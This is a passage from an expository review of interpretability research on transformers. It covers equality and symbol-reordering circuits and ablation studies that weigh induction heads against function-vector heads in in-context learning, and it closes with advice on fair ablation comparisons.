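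Attention is therefore not necessary for learning equality. The successful networks in these studies all encode a symbol the same way wherever it occurs. Attention layers do this by default, but an MLP does it only if its inputs are prepared that way. Attention may still make equality easier to learn and to use in more settings. Li and Webb's transformer reached its highest accuracy after about 20,000 training steps and their MLP after about 40,000, although the two also differed in size. More importantly, their prompts always had five tokens, with the items to compare in fixed places. An attention head applies the same query and key matrices at every position, so it can match a symbol with a copy at any distance. The MLP has separate weights for each position, so if the items moved around, it would have to learn many of the comparisons separately.

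### Same and different in images

Equality is harder to define in images, where a model first has to work out what the objects are. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. The models had to decide whether two objects had the same shape and colour. Those pretrained with the CLIP or DINOv2 method were right on at least 97% of new images. In the early layers, patches attended mainly to other patches of the same object. The middle layers then compared the two objects.

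Lepori and colleagues found separate subspaces for shape and colour and used them to test how generally the models compare objects. They took two objects that differed only in colour and gave both the same artificial colour vector, which should change the answer to "same". This worked well for the sum of two familiar colour vectors and somewhat for mixtures of them, but not for random vectors. A comparison based on the identity matrix would work for any vector, so these models seem to have learned one that works only near familiar vectors. Random vectors may also have disrupted later layers in other ways.

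A model trained from scratch reached only 76.5% on new images. Adding a training objective that kept shape and colour in separate subspaces raised this to 94.6%, which suggests that part of the difficulty was in representing the objects rather than comparing them.

### A learned rule for reordering symbols

Some rules specify the order of symbols, as when two items swap places. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced how a small transformer applies such rules. In each prompt, symbols stand for colours, and a function symbol between two others rearranges them. If B means blue and D means pink, the definition "B S D = pink blue pink" shows that S gives the third symbol's colour, then the first's, then the third's again. If A means red, the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue".

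The model has an encoder, which reads the whole prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Its circuit works in three steps:

1. In the definition, each colour receives the place of its symbol on the left. Pink gets 3 and blue gets 1, so the rule becomes 3, 1, 3.
2. The colours in the question receive their own places. Red gets 1 and blue gets 3.
3. For each word of the answer, the decoder takes the next place from the rule, finds the colour with the same place in the question and copies it.

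The last step checks whether two places are equal, so the same rule can rearrange any colours. Tang and colleagues tested this by swapping the places attached to the two symbols in the question. The main output head then attended to the other colour, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Accuracy didn't fall further because other heads do similar work and the swap only partly changed the model's output. Linear probes on the model's activations could not identify which function a prompt used. The model apparently reads the order from the definition each time and doesn't store a separate representation of the function, whereas Llama has heads that write function vectors.

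The test prompts combined colours and functions in new ways, but their symbols had all appeared in training. The circuit also depends on a fixed layout. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the function symbol to the front, writing "S A B" instead of "A S B".

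## Which heads a model's behaviour depends on

Researchers usually identify matching heads by their attention patterns, but a head with the right pattern may add little to the model's answer or even make it worse. The longest debate about what such heads contribute is over induction heads, which early work credited with most in-context learning.

### The 2022 claim and two measures of in-context learning

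Researchers measure "in-context learning" in two different ways. One is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers a new case correctly after a prompt containing several worked examples of the task, such as English words with their French translations. The other is how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token of ordinary text than at the 50th. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses this second measure because it doesn't require choosing particular tasks.

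By this measure, the paper proposed, induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. The claim includes heads that match and copy similar content instead of identical tokens. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence:

| Induction heads account for | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
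| most in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The causal ratings are based mainly on the more than 50,000 single-head ablations of small models described earlier. The compute needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model.

The researchers also tested induction heads in large models. In one test, each line contained two words, such as a month and an animal, followed by a number determined by the types of the words. After "January bird", an induction head in a 13-billion-parameter model attended mostly to the line "April fish" rather than "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to lines of the same type. Such a head could help with few-shot learning, but the test doesn't show that the model's answers depend on it.

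The loss measure also hardly varies with model size once induction heads have formed, although few-shot learning improves greatly with size. Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins.

Removing a head can even raise the score. Suppose removing a head raises the loss from 4.0 to 4.5 at the 50th token and from 3.6 to 3.9 at the 500th. The model now predicts both tokens less well, but the score, which is the difference between the two losses, has grown from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues saw the score rise after removing most heads other than induction heads. They suggest that these heads helped with tokens the model could also predict from the context, so the model gained more from the context once the heads were gone.

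### Removing induction heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads) with averages from other text. As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

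In one task, the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table shows accuracy after ten examples; guessing would give 50%.

| Task and model | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
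|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| letters, Llama | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| letters, InternLM2 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| words, Llama | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| words, InternLM2 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Removing induction heads (3% of all heads) lowered Llama's score on the letter task by 39.8 points, to near chance. Removing random heads lowered it by 11.6 points, so about 28 points of the drop are specific to the induction heads.

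Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. In the letter task, this meant blocking attention based on earlier labels, line breaks and colons. With 3% of heads blocked, accuracy fell to 58.7% in Llama and 61.2% in InternLM2. In InternLM2, the block did more harm than removing the heads, perhaps because the blocked heads attended to irrelevant tokens and copied those. These results tie the effect to a particular attention pattern, although a head that found the labels by another method would also lose access to them.

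For ordinary language tasks, the researchers measured how much more accurate the model was with ten examples than with none. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing 1% of Llama's heads reduced this gain by 63.8%, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task the gain fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On every task except hate-speech detection, the removal hurt performance with examples more than performance without them, so general damage to the model doesn't explain most of the results.

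### Function-vector heads

These experiments don't show whether the heads matter because they match prefixes. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task, such as "give the opposite". To find such heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer show the task, and replace the head's output with the average. The head's function-vector score is how much this raises the model's output for the right answer.

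Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors. An experiment that removes many heads of one kind will therefore also remove some of the other.

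The researchers replaced the outputs of 1–20% of heads with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as in Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, but removing function-vector heads reduced it even more. They then repeated the test, leaving the top 2% of heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random ones, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

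The loss measure ranked the heads differently. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, though the two effects were closer in larger models. This makes sense because names and phrases often recur in ordinary text, and copying them lowers the loss. In Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot tasks, the prompt generally doesn't contain the correct output, so the model can't answer by copying alone, whereas in Crosbie and Shutova's tasks the answer is always a label that appears in the examples. The two papers' results therefore agree better than their conclusions suggest.

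The comparison also favours function-vector heads because the researchers chose them for their effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, which prevents the same prompts from counting twice but doesn't remove this difference. If a shared head both matches prefixes and carries the task, leaving it intact can't show which function the model needs.

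Several function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. A model may therefore have needed induction heads during training even if it hardly uses induction for few-shot tasks once trained.

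### Induction heads in a speech model

A similar ablation worked in SpiritLM, which reads both text and speech tokens. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw and colleagues gave it written sentences paired with recordings, followed by a new sentence to speak. They set the outputs of 50 heads (about 5% of the total) to zero and checked the words in the resulting speech.

Removing the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on speech tokens, or the 50 with the highest scores on text tokens, greatly reduced performance. Removing 50 random heads had only a small effect. The two lists shared 25 heads. Removing only the 25 heads unique to the speech list reduced performance about as much as removing a full list, while removing the 25 unique to the text list reduced it less.

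The abstract says that the ablation "completely removes" in-context learning, but the results section describes a substantial drop. Part of that drop may be unrelated to learning from examples. Each speech token covers only 25 milliseconds, so heads that follow repeated tokens may help the model to produce any intelligible speech. The random heads came from the whole model rather than from matching layers, so they are a weaker control than Crosbie and Shutova's. The experiment also didn't separate induction heads from function-vector heads.

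### When the attention pattern misleads

Xu's June 2026 paper *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* tests more directly whether attention patterns identify the heads a model needs. Xu studied Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about a billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. For the sentences about who lives in which city, Xu picked the five heads in each model that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the right city. The table shows each model's accuracy and how many percentage points it changed after different ablations.

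| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (accuracy) | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| five selected heads | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| five random heads in the same layers | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |
| previous-token heads | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |
| induction heads | −13.8 | −17.6 | about −6 |
| five heads selected after excluding first-token heads | −16.2 | −0.8 | +3 |

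In Pythia, removing the five heads that seemed to find the answer raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. Removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five were first-token heads, meaning their strongest pattern on a standard test was attention to the first token of the text. Xu suggests that what these heads write after attending to the first token competes with the answer. One could test this by blocking only their attention to that token and leaving the rest of their output unchanged.

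Excluding first-token heads from the selection gave a better set in Pythia, but not in the other models. In OLMo, all five selected heads were first-token heads, and three of them helped the model when tested individually, so the exclusion discards useful heads. It also leaves few candidates, because 78% of OLMo's heads are first-token heads, compared with 54% of Pythia's. In OLMoE, the selected heads mattered little more than random ones.

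The previous-token heads had the largest effect in OLMo and OLMoE, although they don't fetch the city themselves. This would fit a circuit that matches the repeated words "Ben lives in". But many circuits can use a record of the preceding token, so this result alone doesn't identify the binding mechanism.

Measuring only accuracy can also miss an effect. On the indirect-object task, removing five heads that attend to the subject's name left OLMoE's accuracy almost unchanged, but the right name's average lead over the wrong one fell from 3.95 to 0.95 logits.

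### Better copying with fewer induction heads

The number of induction heads is also a poor guide to how well a model copies. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a separate copying component to the output of transformers with up to 1.7 billion parameters. It compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one, and the softmax of the scores gives each position τ a weight α(τ). The model's probability for a token v is then

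p(v) = (1 − λ) p_LM(v) + λ Σ_{τ: x_τ = v} α(τ)

where p_LM is the ordinary prediction, x_τ is the token at position τ, and λ is the share of the prediction that comes from copying. The model sets λ anew at every position.

On the sequence 7 2 9 7, the component should point to the 2. Its key at the 2 must encode that the previous token was a 7, so the model still needs something like a previous-token head. But the component can do the matching in place of the induction head, and it copies the token directly, whereas an induction head writes a vector from which the unembedding has to pick out the right token among the whole vocabulary.

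Godey and Artzi gave the models 64 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and counted the heads that put more than 0.3 of their attention on the expected next token. The 1.7-billion-parameter models with the copying component had four such heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. With the component, models in which some or all layers could attend to the whole text predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. Ordinary models got worse as the repeat moved further away. With 1,024 tokens before the repeat, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 from uniform guessing.

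The count measures where heads attend, so it doesn't show whether copying depends on the remaining four heads. Testing that would require removing those heads and the new component separately. The comparison does show that an ordinary model can have many heads with the induction pattern and still copy poorly.

Part of the difference comes from training. According to Godey and Artzi, the gradient loses over 99% of its size as it passes back through an ordinary output layer, because the layer compresses a signal for every vocabulary entry into far fewer dimensions. The copying component gives the gradient a second route, and blocking that route removed most of the component's benefit. The component also didn't help models that predict single bytes, whose vocabulary is small enough to avoid this compression.

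On a task that only required repeating a single symbol, ordinary models with 135 million parameters reached 34% accuracy with a vocabulary of 512,000, while models with the component solved it at every vocabulary size. The task requires no search for an earlier match, so the result supports Singh and colleagues' suggestion that a large vocabulary makes copying itself harder to learn.

### Compensation by other heads

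Ablation is hard to interpret because the rest of a model can make up for a missing head, as happens with GPT-2 small's name movers. Suppose one head gives the right answer a lead of 3 in logits, and a later head supplies the same lead only if the earlier one fails. Removing either head alone leaves the lead unchanged, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but removing both eliminates the lead.

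A chain of heads has the opposite problem, because the heads' individual effects can add up to more than their combined effect. If an answer has a lead of 3 that depends on both a previous-token head and an induction head, removing either one can eliminate the whole lead, and adding the two effects would give 6. Individual effects therefore can't be treated as shares of a behaviour. Olsson and colleagues make the same point about in-context learning, and suggest that some MLP mechanisms may use two heads but still work reasonably well with one.

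Xu's results include several such interactions. On the indirect-object task, removing Pythia's five name-mover candidates raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing five heads that attend to the subject lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with about 26 if the effects had added up, and on average the model then scored the wrong name above the right one. The name-mover candidates seemed unnecessary only while the heads that attend to the subject were intact.

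The effects on variable binding aren't additive either. Removing any one of Pythia's five selected heads raised accuracy by at least 13 points, so the individual effects sum to at least 65 points, but removing all five together raised it by only 37.4. This contradicts the paper's statement that group effects are roughly the sum of individual ones.

Olsson and colleagues froze later attention patterns in their small models, so later heads could not compensate for an ablation by changing where they attended, though MLP layers could still have compensated. The studies by Crosbie and Shutova and by Yin and Steinhardt let the rest of the model respond to the ablation. In Yin and Steinhardt's test, function-vector heads may therefore have partly compensated for the missing induction heads. Their result shows that large models can do few-shot tasks without most induction heads, but an intact model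 may still use them.

### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers comparing two matching mechanisms should select the heads for both in the same way. If they choose one group for its effect on the model's answers, they should choose the other for that effect too, and the test should use different prompts from the selection. They should then remove equal numbers of heads, first from each group alone and then from both together, and separately test any heads that the groups share.

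The random controls should be drawn several times from the same layers as the selected heads. In Xu's test of continuing sequences such as the days of the week, removing five selected heads from OLMo's first layer lowered accuracy by 80.5 points. Removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1, so the 80.5-point drop is not decisive on its own. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also matches the number of random heads in each layer, and expresses each drop relative to the same model's intact score, which helps when models start from different levels of accuracy.

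A study needs to report accuracy with and without examples to support a claim about few-shot learning, and the losses at both positions, not only their difference, to support one about predicting long texts. In either case, it should also report accuracy together with the margin between the right and wrong answers, since the margin can change while the answer stays the same.

Removing a whole head also removes any other functions it has. A better test makes literal induction and function vectors predict different answers, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for the position, name and pointer mechanisms. For example, a prompt could mention "hot soup", give several pairs of opposites, and end by asking for the opposite of "hot". Literal induction would favour "soup", and a function vector for opposites would favour "cold". Researchers could then block only the attention from the last "hot" to "soup",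 or replace only the function vector, and see which answer loses probability.
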